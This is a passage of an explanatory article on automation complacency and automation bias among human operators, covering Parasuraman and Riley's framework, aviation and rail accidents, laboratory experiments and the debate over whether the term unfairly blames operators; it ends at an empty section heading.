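# Automation complacency in accidents, and the dispute over blaming the operator

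## What automation complacency means: Parasuraman and Riley's account

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to watch it less closely than they should, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying it in aviation in the 1970s and have since looked for it on ships, railways and roads, and in hospitals. Accident investigators also use the term, often alongside "over-reliance", when a crew kept trusting equipment that was no longer working properly.

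The operator, who has to watch the automated system, is whoever runs or supervises it at the time, such as a pilot, ship's officer, driver or clinician. Automation changes the operator's job, which helps explain why operators stop watching.

### From doing a task to watching it

Much of the later work starts from *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review by Parasuraman, a university psychologist, and Riley, a researcher at the engineering firm Honeywell. They define automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform. The degree of automation varies, from a machine that only offers advice to one that acts and leaves the person to object.

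A pilot flying by hand, for example, has to keep reading the altimeter to know which way to move the controls. Once an autopilot holds the altitude, the pilot no longer needs the reading to control the plane. Checking the altimeter becomes a separate task, and it nearly always shows that nothing is wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety non-profit, describes pilots who evaluate what the computer has worked out and then choose between "stopping automated control or allowing it to continue".

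Bender et al. (2025) write that flight-deck automation makes flying easier and reduces the pilot's workload, but that it can also lead to complacency, a weaker grasp of what the aircraft is doing, and a decline in manual flying skills. The decline in skills matters most when the automation fails, because the pilot must then take back a task that he or she no longer practises. Earl Wiener, an American researcher who spent much of his career on cockpit automation, argued in a paper from the 1980s that the "time-honored recommendation" to make humans the monitors of automatic devices needed rethinking. He held that designers should bring the pilot back into a more active role, with computers to support the pilot's decisions.

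Researchers define the normative monitoring rate as how often an ideal operator would check the automation, given its reliability, the time and attention each check takes, and the consequences of missing a failure. A nurse with one infusion pump and a ship's officer with thirty displays have different rates. Complacency in the strict sense means checking less often than this rate and missing something as a result. A missed failure therefore doesn't establish complacency by itself, because an operator who checks at the right intervals will still miss a fault that starts and does its damage between two checks.

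### How the word entered air safety

The word "complacency" was used more loosely before it acquired this strict sense. In 1976 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began to collect confidential reports from pilots and others about incidents that fell short of accidents. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) included complacency among their categories for these reports and defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

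That definition combines a feeling, a lapse of attention and a false belief. It does not mention automation, so it also fits a pilot who skips the fuel check because the ground crew always fills the tanks. It also requires an investigator to judge whether the pilot's assumption was unjustified, which depends on what the pilot had good reason to believe at the time. This is hard to judge after a crash, when almost any assumption about the aircraft looks unjustified.

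Wiener took up the word in a 1981 conference paper, *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?*, and defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He reported a survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half of whom named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey is good evidence that the word meant something to professional pilots, but it is weak evidence about what causes accidents, because the captains were giving opinions, mostly about other people's accidents, and nobody had measured how closely those crews had been watching their instruments.

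The definitions of complacency then in use did not make it easier to measure. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes an earlier article that traces complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge, and attributes hurried checklists, neglected instruments and poor judgement to it. A condition that good training produces and that can appear in nearly any mistake is very hard to test for. Wiener responded by asking for experiments. Twelve years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance.

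### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

By 1997, Parasuraman and Riley could draw on that experiment and two decades of accident reports. They chose four terms to cover everything that can go right or wrong between people and automation.

*Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence it, but they also influence one another, and individuals differ so widely that Parasuraman and Riley thought it difficult to predict what an operator would do. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a 2026 summary of their paper, gives several reasons. Two studies found no relation between people's attitudes to automation and their actual reliance on it. Operators say they use automation when they are busy, yet changing a task's difficulty in the laboratory often does not change their choices. Some operators ignore a helpful aid because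 deciding whether to use it takes effort. Trust is a better predictor when compared with self-confidence; people tend to hand a task over when they trust the machine more than their own skill.

That last finding rests partly on experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s, which *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes. Volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one of the subsystems failed from time to time. The volunteers rarely switched between the two. Some preferred manual control and others preferred the automation, and most kept to their choice for the rest of the session, even when failures occurred. An earlier theory had predicted that trust would drop sharply after a failure and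 recover slowly, which might have led people to switch more often.

*Misuse* is relying on automation more than it deserves, which an operator can do while following every instruction in the manual. It leads to missed failures and skewed decisions. Parasuraman and Riley name three influences on how well people monitor. The first is workload, because an operator with other tasks has less attention left for a machine that seems to be working. In their simulator studies, people caught more than 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand, and far fewer when automation did the monitoring and other tasks kept them busy. The second is the automation's reliability and consistency, since a system that performs identically hour after hour gives the operator no reason to look. The third is how clearly the equipment displays its own state; a large change in what an autopilot is doing may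 appear to the crew as a few changed letters on a panel.

*Disuse* is the opposite failing, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Its commonest cause, in their account, is the false alarm. Operators who have heard too many come to ignore the next one, or respond slowly, or physically disable the alarm, and this last is the example that recurs in the literature. Such operators look reckless until one does the arithmetic. The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on three quantities: the base rate *b* (how often the dangerous condition occurs), the hit rate *h* (how often the alarm sounds when the danger is real) and the false-alarm rate *f* (how often it sounds when there is no danger). The formula is

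*P*(danger | alarm) = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a danger arises once in 1,000 occasions, and the alarm catches 99% of real cases but also sounds on 5% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 occasions, it will sound correctly 99 times and wrongly 4,995 times, so roughly one alarm in fifty is real. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, about one in eleven is real, which is still a poor record for something that interrupts people at work. A designer who fears missing a real danger will set the alarm to go off more readily, which causes more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse, such as an operator disabling the alarm, often arises because whoever set the threshold ignored the base rate.

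Parasuraman and Riley call it *abuse* when designers automate functions, or managers introduce automation, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". A company automates whatever is technically possible or saves money, and leaves the remaining tasks to the operator. Such automation, they write, "tends to define the operator's roles as by-products".

*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* gives the example of the weight-on-wheels sensor, which designers include in aircraft to prevent pilots from using ground-only equipment in the air. If the sensor fails after touchdown, it locks the pilot out of equipment that he or she now needs. The design has moved the possibility of human error from the pilot to the designer, who is not on board.

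Their other example is a collision on a transit railway where drivers were not allowed manual control in bad weather. It matches a crash on the Washington Metro in January 1996. The details here come from an account carried by the American rail union BLET. During a snowstorm, an automatically operated train could not stop on icy track at Shady Grove station and ran into a parked one. The crash killed the moving train's operator, Darel Callands. Metro operators had normally driven by hand in rain and ice, but the head of operations had told them to use manual control only in emergencies, because he assumed that heavy manual braking was wearing out the wheels too soon. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that looks into transport accidents, concluded that Metro was relying too heavily on its computerised operating system. This over-reliance was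 the organisation's rather than that of Callands, who had a manual control but was under orders not to use it except in an emergency.

### Who the account faults

Parasuraman and Riley write that abuse can also "promote misuse and disuse of automation by human operators". Abuse can lead to misuse when designers automate everything they can and leave the operator mainly with monitoring. If the automation works well, managers then give the operator other tasks. The operator has to divide attention between those tasks and a reliable machine that gives little sign of its own state, and in their review Parasuraman and Riley expect monitoring to fail under these conditions.

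Engineers determine how reliable a system is and what its displays show, and managers determine most of the workload. None of these three influences on misuse is a trait of the operator's character, and the paper contains little theory about lazy or overconfident pilots.

Parasuraman and Riley do not excuse operators either. They treat operators' trust, self-confidence and individual differences as influences on the use of automation, and in *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* they recommend that employers teach operators to make rational decisions about when to rely on a machine. They also want the operator to stay involved and in authority, even where full automation might do a job better, because, they argue, only a human can hold fiduciary responsibility, meaning a duty of care towards the people who depend on the system. Operators with real authority can fairly be held responsible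 for how they use it, but the Metro's rule had taken much of that authority away from the train operator.

Later writers have tended to keep misuse and disuse but drop abuse. Dzindolet and colleagues open their framework with people who under-use automated aids and people who rely on them too much. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, sort flawed partnerships between people and machines into misuse and disuse. They illustrate excessive trust with the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, and lack of trust with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Bender et al. summarise the 1997 paper as a classification of pilots' behaviour into use, misuse or disuse.

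Experimenters can reasonably leave abuse out of their studies, because a volunteer in a laboratory can over-rely on an aid or ignore it, but only designers and managers can commit abuse. The omission matters more in an accident investigation. A report that names only the crew's over-reliance as a cause uses half of Parasuraman and Riley's theory and leaves out the half about the people who gave the crew their task.

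### Complacency and automation bias

Misuse covers two kinds of failure that are easily confused. Complacency is a failure of attention, in which the operator does not watch the automation enough. Automation bias is a failure of judgement, in which the operator accepts the automation's output instead of looking for the relevant information and weighing it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996, and Dzindolet and colleagues quote their definition, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut).

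A household shows complacency when it pays its bills by automatic transfer, stops reading its bank statements, and so never notices that the electricity company has charged it twice. A driver shows automation bias when he knows there is a football match in town this afternoon but still follows the satnav's route past the stadium. He looked at the route and had the facts to question it, but did not weigh the two against each other.

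Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and misses the mistake because the spell-checker didn't underline it. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as when the writer accepts the spell-checker's incorrect change to a colleague's surname. Automation bias and complacency overlap in omission errors. An operator who wasn't watching looks much the same from the outside as one who took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, and an investigator with only a record of what the crew did may be unable to tell them apart.

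Experiments can separate some of this by controlling when people see the machine's advice. Dzindolet and colleagues describe two studies that used about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Half the pictures contained one soldier in some degree of camouflage, and each picture appeared for about three quarters of a second. In one study, a computer aid displayed "present" or "absent" before the participants answered. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants erred on 27% of the pictures that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, whatever its stated reliability. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse than disuse.

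In the other study, participants gave their own answers before seeing the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly picked trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the aid had far outperformed them, 81% chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter explained that they trusted themselves more than the aid.

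The researchers concluded that advice given beforehand draws people into over-reliance, and that without it they lean towards neglect. The comparison is loose, because one study scored judgements picture by picture and the other scored a single bet at the end. A photograph that a contrast detector misjudges may well mislead a student too, which would raise the 27% without any reliance on the aid. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that some people are simply complacent, because similar volunteers, with similar pictures and a similar aid, looked too trusting or too stubborn depending on which procedure the experimenters chose.

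Real accidents mix these things further. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a radio beacon into the flight computer. The computer listed matching beacons and the crew, out of habit, took the first, which was in Bogotá, well behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards hit a mountain. One can class this as a commission error, and Dzindolet and colleagues use the story to show that people and computers do not always make a good team. But other people had given two beacons nearly identical codes and written the software that listed the distant one first.

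### The dispute

SKYbrary's aviation safety entry *Complacency* reports that some people in the field would rather drop the word. They object that it has no precise definition and gives "an illusion of understanding" of where risk comes from. Others answer that operators do monitor reliable machines too little, that experiments can measure the shortfall, and that dropping the word would not remove the problem. Even if the shortfall is real, it may not explain a given accident, because an attentive operator might have missed the same failure. If it does explain the accident, people can still disagree about whether to hold the operator responsible or the people who designed a job that consisted of monitoring.

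## The case that complacency is a measurable failure of attention

People who defend the term "complacency" have to show that operators miss more failures when they supervise automation than when they do the same job by hand. They also have to show that the misses come from how operators divide their attention, since tiredness or a badly drawn gauge would cause misses too. An accident report can't show this, but an experimenter can test it, because he or she decides when the automation fails, knows exactly what there was to see, and can run the task again without the automation.

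### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave volunteers at a desktop flight simulator three simultaneous on-screen tasks. The volunteers used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of one window, and in another they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. The computer did the third task, which was to watch four engine gauges for faults.

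Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described the main experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy. Each gauge had a pointer that normally wavered around the centre. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted off centre to represent a fault. The automation usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself.

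Twenty-four adults did this for four half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (88%) or nine (56%, though Parasuraman later gave this figure as 52%). For the other half, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected participants to monitor less well when reliability was constant. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device on first encountering it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way.

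The volunteers with steady automation detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with fluctuating automation. The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the next eleven. For the last twenty minutes the researchers shut the automation off, and the steady group improved but did not catch up.

The obvious alternative explanations don't fit. Both groups had monitored equally well by hand beforehand, and they responded equally fast to the failures they noticed. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the fluctuating group's better monitoring did not come from neglecting those tasks.

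In another experiment, volunteers monitored only the gauges, without the joystick and fuel tasks. They detected nearly every fault, whether or not the automation behaved consistently. People could therefore see the faults, but missed them when they had other tasks and the automation had been behaving consistently. For this reason, Parasuraman and his co-authors attributed the problem to attention.

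Among volunteers with automation of constant reliability, those whose aid missed seven faults in sixteen monitored no better than those whose aid missed two, even though they had good reason to watch such a poor aid. This does not fit well with the usual explanation that good automation lulls people. However, May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, although still fewer than when they monitored by hand. The level of reliability therefore probably matters, but the first of these experiments is better evidence about the effect of keeping it constant.

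There is also a problem with the instructions. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, and in the same breath told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. A volunteer who took the first half seriously would look at the gauges rarely. This may explain part of the low 33%. It can't explain the difference between 33% and 82%, because both groups heard the same thing. (Whether it was sensible to look rarely is a separate objection, which critics raised later.)

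On these figures, person and machine together would catch slightly more faults with the fluctuating system than with the better of the two steady ones. The steady system caught 14 of 16 faults, and a volunteer who noticed a third of the remaining two would bring the total to about 92%. The fluctuating system caught only 11.5 on average, but its more watchful supervisor would bring the total to about 95%. This assumes that the 33% detection rate applies to both levels of steady reliability, which seems fair because the researchers found no difference between them.

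### Rarer failures, and people who do it for a living

Engine monitors on airliners don't fail several times in ten minutes. A sceptic could accept everything above and still doubt that it applies to equipment that almost never fails, or to licensed operators.

An earlier experiment gave the sceptic some support. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours. Some had a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on course to come too close together. The aid failed twice, once early and once late, and the people who had it showed no reliable sign of complacency. But with two failures per person, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Its participants also had no task besides monitoring, a condition in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found no complacency either.

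Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore kept the competing tasks but had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the people who also had manual tasks caught the failure, and people were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A single event per person is a crude measure, but it is closer to what an operator faces than sixteen faults every ten minutes.

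In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. About a third of the participants noticed the missed target, and about two thirds noticed the false alarm. Those who didn't notice the errors came away trusting the system more, since they had seen it make no mistakes.

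Most of the volunteers in this literature were students, who faced no real consequences for missing a simulated failure. Professionals do somewhat better but are still affected. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested general aviation pilots in a simulator and found that they caught fewer engine malfunctions with an alerting system than without one. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave working air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it worked, but when it failed to flag a conflict, fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had no aid.

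Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment by Victor Riley that supports the same conclusion. Participants sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a marker, and they could hand the sorting to an automated system. A third of the pilots he tested kept using the system throughout a period when it was failing. Students were reluctant to use it even before it failed (35% used it in normal conditions and 50% under high workload), but the failure did not make them more reluctant.

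Incident reports provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Gawron reports that Jones and Endsley (1996) examined 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in NASA's confidential reporting system to find out why pilots had lost track of their situation. The largest problem was a failure to monitor available information, most often because another task had distracted the pilots. The researchers counted over-reliance on automation separately. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines TriStar that crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew were absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on, and none of them noticed that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. The accident looks much like the 1993 experiment, with a steady automated system, a manual task that seemed urgent, and a gauge that nobody was reading. But incident reports come from people explaining their own lapses,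 who may blame distraction because it is a comfortable explanation.

### What the eyes show, and what they don't

If complacency is a failure of attention, it should affect where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who detected it. In the near-perfect automation experiment, the people who caught the failures had looked at the relevant feed for longer and returned to it more often. Eye movements are much better evidence than a missed failure alone, because they show an operator checking less before anything has gone wrong.

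Attention involves more than where someone looks, though. Duley and colleagues (1997) used the same kind of simulator as the 1993 experiment but laid the engine gauges over the joystick task, so participants following the target were already looking where a fault would appear. They still missed the automation's failures. Parasuraman later took this as a sign that attention can leave a display while the eyes stay on it.

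Complacency is harder to measure than the eye-tracking results suggest. An eye tracker can show that an operator didn't look, but not whether an operator who looked took anything in. In an attempt to address this, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes separate patterns of eye movement for people who have disengaged from a supervisory task and for people who are still doing it with less vigilance. If those patterns hold up outside the laboratory, researchers could stop treating the two lapses as one.

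### Following the machine's advice

The experiments so far concern failures that automation kept quiet about. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked on the neighbouring problem of automation bias.

An early sign of complacency came from a simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which airline crews faced ambiguous indications of engine trouble. Among crews whose electronic checklist sensed the aircraft's state, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews using a paper checklist. The study had few crews, so the exact percentages mean little. But the electronic checklist, introduced partly to stop crews from skipping items, appears to have led them to discuss the evidence less.

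*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed to carry out a command, such as capturing a new altitude, without alerting them. They missed about 55% of these failures. The scenarios also included a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed any sign of fire and they had said beforehand that they would want more than a warning message before diagnosing one.

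When the researchers asked the pilots afterwards how they had decided, about two thirds recalled at least one further sign of fire that had never been there. This is probably the most striking finding in this literature. It is also a warning to investigators, because a pilot who sincerely reports having cross-checked the instruments may be describing what a fire would have looked like. The experiment doesn't show whether the pilots looked at the engine instruments and saw what they expected, or didn't look and filled in the gap later.

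Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only afterwards, so it can't establish that a sense of responsibility makes pilots careful. Careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel responsible.

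None of this work included people doing the same task without automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) did, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

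On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without one missed 0.18 (3%). On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student never followed it, and 23% followed it every time.

The published abstract reports that people without automation outperformed those who had it, but this is true only for the events the aid got wrong. On the 88 events where the aid gave correct advice, students with it responded correctly to 83 and students without it to 72. Over all 100 events, the aided group was still ahead, by 89 to 84. The aid was therefore worth having if every event counts the same, but not if a mistake on one of the twelve bad events did at least a little under twice as much harm as a mistake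 elsewhere. In a cockpit or a hospital, mistakes on the events that automation gets wrong may well be the more harmful ones, but nobody can tell that from the error rates.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

By 2010, researchers had studied complacency and automation bias largely separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both bodies of work and argued that they describe overlapping effects in which attention plays a central role. Their model is easiest to follow with a single operator in mind, such as a pilot whose aircraft has a system that monitors the engines and announces any fault.

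The pilot begins with some readiness to leave the system alone, which Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential. It depends partly on the pilot's general attitude to machines and partly on how reliable and consistent this system has been. Its main component is trust, which grows with every hour the system runs without a visible mistake.

Trust in automation has little effect on monitoring by itself. A pilot with nothing to do but watch the engines will probably keep watching them. But when the radio, the weather and the approach also need attention, the pilot can most easily take it from the engine gauges, either by looking at them less often or by taking in less when looking. If the system also offers advice, the same shortage of attention appears as automation bias, in which the pilot reads the recommendation and skips some of the readings behind it.

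As long as the system works, this does no harm. The pilot gets more done, sees no errors and trusts the system a little more, and so pays even less attention to the engines on the next flight. In the model, this loop explains why complacency should deepen with time. When the system does fail, a pilot who wasn't attending makes an omission error if the system gives no warning and a commission error if it gives bad advice. If the pilot notices a failure, trust drops, and for a while the pilot pays proper attention to the gauges again.

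The model fits the 33% and 82% detection rates, because trust has time to build when automation is steady but not when it fluctuates. It also explains why detection stays high when operators have no competing task to draw their attention away. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from their review that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that experts show it as well as novices, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. These findings would be hard to explain if complacency and automation bias came from inexperience or laziness.

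The model is loose, however. Personal, situational and technical factors all interact in it, and it does not quantify their effects. A designer cannot use it to predict how far a given amount of trust will reduce checking, or how busy a pilot must be before workload matters. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves offer it as a heuristic framework for further research.

### Weak links

Trust is the first link in the chain, but measurements of it predict behaviour poorly. Skitka's students believed on average that their aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still missed two fifths of the events that it failed to announce. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites other work in which people underestimate imperfect aids. Complacency therefore can't simply be an inflated opinion of the machine, because a person can have a low opinion of an aid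 and still rely on it to save effort.

Some studies support the link between trust and reduced monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively, and later eye-tracking work has linked greater trust to looking at the automation less. In one of the founding experiments, described in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and reported that they monitored a component less as they came to trust it more. But when Lee and colleagues repeated the task in 2021, their data showed patterns inconsistent with the original.

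If people withdraw attention from an automated task to spend it on manual ones, the manual ones ought to improve. A less familiar difficulty is that they only sometimes do. In another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992, people followed the target with the joystick more accurately when automation took over either the gauges or the fuel. But Skitka's students followed their target no better with an aid than without one, and they didn't find the work any easier. In the experiment with steady and fluctuating automation, the group that neglected the gauges did no better at the joystick or the fuel. Either the measures were too coarse to pick up the gain, or some of the attention that people withdrew didn't go to the manual tasks.

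People also differ a great deal, and it is not clear what the difference consists of. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire to measure complacency potential, including a statement about cash machines saving time over bank tellers. In a 2001 test described by Gawron, Prinzel and colleagues split 40 students at the median score and gave them a version of the three-task simulation. The high scorers did worse at monitoring the automation, as they should if the questionnaire measures complacency. But they also did worse at the joystick task, which was not automated. Complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with one about boredom. The scale may have been picking up people who are absent-minded in general.

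A newer questionnaire does somewhat better. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes one set of items on using automation to relieve workload and another on monitoring it. Only the monitoring items correlated significantly with complacent behaviour (−0.42), accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. The behaviour was hypothetical, since participants reported what they would do.

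Finally, automation fails far more often in these experiments than in real flight. The better system in the 1993 experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, while real flight systems can go for thousands of hours without a failure that the crew needs to catch. The experiments with a single failure suggest that people are worse at detecting rare failures, so the laboratory may understate the problem. But when failures are rare, each check is also less likely to find anything, which changes what a reasonable operator would do. The 33% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often pilots notice failures in flight.

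The kind of failure also differs. In the simulators, the automation failed while the gauges beside it stayed accurate, so an operator who checked them could always detect the problem. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) point out that automation can work exactly as designed when the sensors or other equipment it depends on have failed, and they cite several airline accidents and incidents of this sort. An operator who diligently checks a display fed by the same broken sensor won't discover the failure, and an experiment with accurate gauges can't measure how often that happens.

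### Whether the effect has held

Research since 2025 mostly supports the view that people adjust their monitoring to the automation and the situation, often badly. It gives less support to the idea that they all stop looking.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put people in a driving simulator with a car that drives itself in certain conditions and hands back control in others. When the researchers made the drive riskier, drivers trusted the system less, monitored it more and took over by hand more often. After a failure, their trust fell at once and then recovered completely. Their monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended. One would expect this quick return to normal from the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. The response to risk is a reason for caution about the older experiments, in which nothing was at stake. These drivers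 had permission to do other things while the car drove, so their inattention was not a lapse in the way a pilot's would be.

Workload, the model's other main component, has become no easier to determine. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies of partly automated cars had given mixed results.

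The size of automation bias varies greatly with the task. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes people searching for undersea threats with an aid that marked possible targets. They accepted only about 25% of its wrong cues, whereas Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong instructions, and they ignored about 20% of its correct cues. As they grew tired over several sessions, they trusted the aid less but used it about as much, another case in which behaviour did not follow trust.

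Reviewers who pooled 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and computing found automation bias to be a robust effect. A smaller, more recent collection suggests that it depends heavily on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments in which an AI system gave people recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none used experts on suitable tasks.

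Jamieson and Skraaning found a similar pattern when they tested licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic control-room simulators. The operators did not show the trade-off that many researchers had come to expect, in which people cope worse with a system's failure the more it automates.

These results are in tension with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are as prone to complacency and bias as anyone else. The pilots and controllers in the aviation studies were experts too, and they missed failures and obeyed a false fire warning. Differences in workload may explain some of the discrepancy. Experts in studies of AI recommendations typically consider one case at a time with little else to do, which makes them more like the 1993 volunteers who had only the gauges to watch and missed almost nothing. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because the nuclear operators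 had a whole plant to run.

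## The objection that complacency is rational, or only a label

In most of the experiments so far, researchers counted the failures that people missed and took a high count as a sign of complacency. Neville Moray, who had run the juice-plant experiments with John Lee, and the Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to that inference in their 2000 article *Attention and complacency*, and Moray developed the objection in 2003. They argued that an operator can divide attention as well as possible and still miss failures. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel make the more radical objection that calling a lapse "complacency" renames it without explaining it.

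### Missing a failure while checking often enough

Checking a reliable machine takes time from other work, so an operator with several tasks should check it rarely and will sometimes miss a failure. Bagheri and Jamieson summarize this position in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*: "Complacency implies under-sampling, not missed signals". Moray classified operators as complacent if they check less often than the normative monitoring rate, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutectic" if they check at that rate. Classifying an operator this way requires first working out the normative rate.

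A made-up example shows how one might do so. (The figures are an illustration and describe no real workplace.) An operator looks in from time to time on an automated pump. Each check costs *c*, mostly in time lost from other work. The pump fails at random, on average *λ* times an hour, and stays broken until the next check. Every hour of unnoticed failure costs *d*. If the checks are *T* hours apart, checking costs *c*/*T* per hour. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours before the operator finds it, and failures cost *λdT*/2 per hour. Altogether,

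cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *λdT*/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λd*)).

If *c* is 1, *d* is 100 and the pump fails once in 50 hours (*λ* = 0.02), the best interval is one hour and the average delay in noticing a failure is half an hour. If engineers improve the pump so that it fails once in 5,000 hours (*λ* = 0.0002), the best interval rises to 10 hours and the average delay to five. Over 10,000 hours, the old pump's 200 failures would go unnoticed for a total of 100 hours, and the new pump's two failures for a total of 10. The operator would also make a tenth as many checks, but by the usual measure would have become ten times worse at noticing failures.

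This operator could still look very bad after an accident. Suppose the new pump breaks and nobody notices for nine hours. Someone who checks every 10 hours, as he should, will sometimes take that long to notice, and so will someone who checks every 20 hours, half as often as he should. A delay of about nine hours is twice as likely with the first operator, because the second one's delays are spread over twice the range. Only a delay of more than 10 hours would show that the operator had been checking too seldom, and even then the investigator would need to know the right interval.

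Being somewhat complacent also carries a smaller penalty than one might expect. Checking every 20 hours raises the total cost 25% above the minimum, the same increase as checking every five. An operator who keeps checking the new pump every hour, out of habit or anxiety, raises the total cost to about five times the minimum.

All this assumes that a check always reveals the failure and that harm builds up evenly until someone finds it. Neither assumption holds when a failure does its damage in seconds. The operator then has to check very often or accept that checking will seldom help, and a good alarm may be better than either.

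### Who sets the costs

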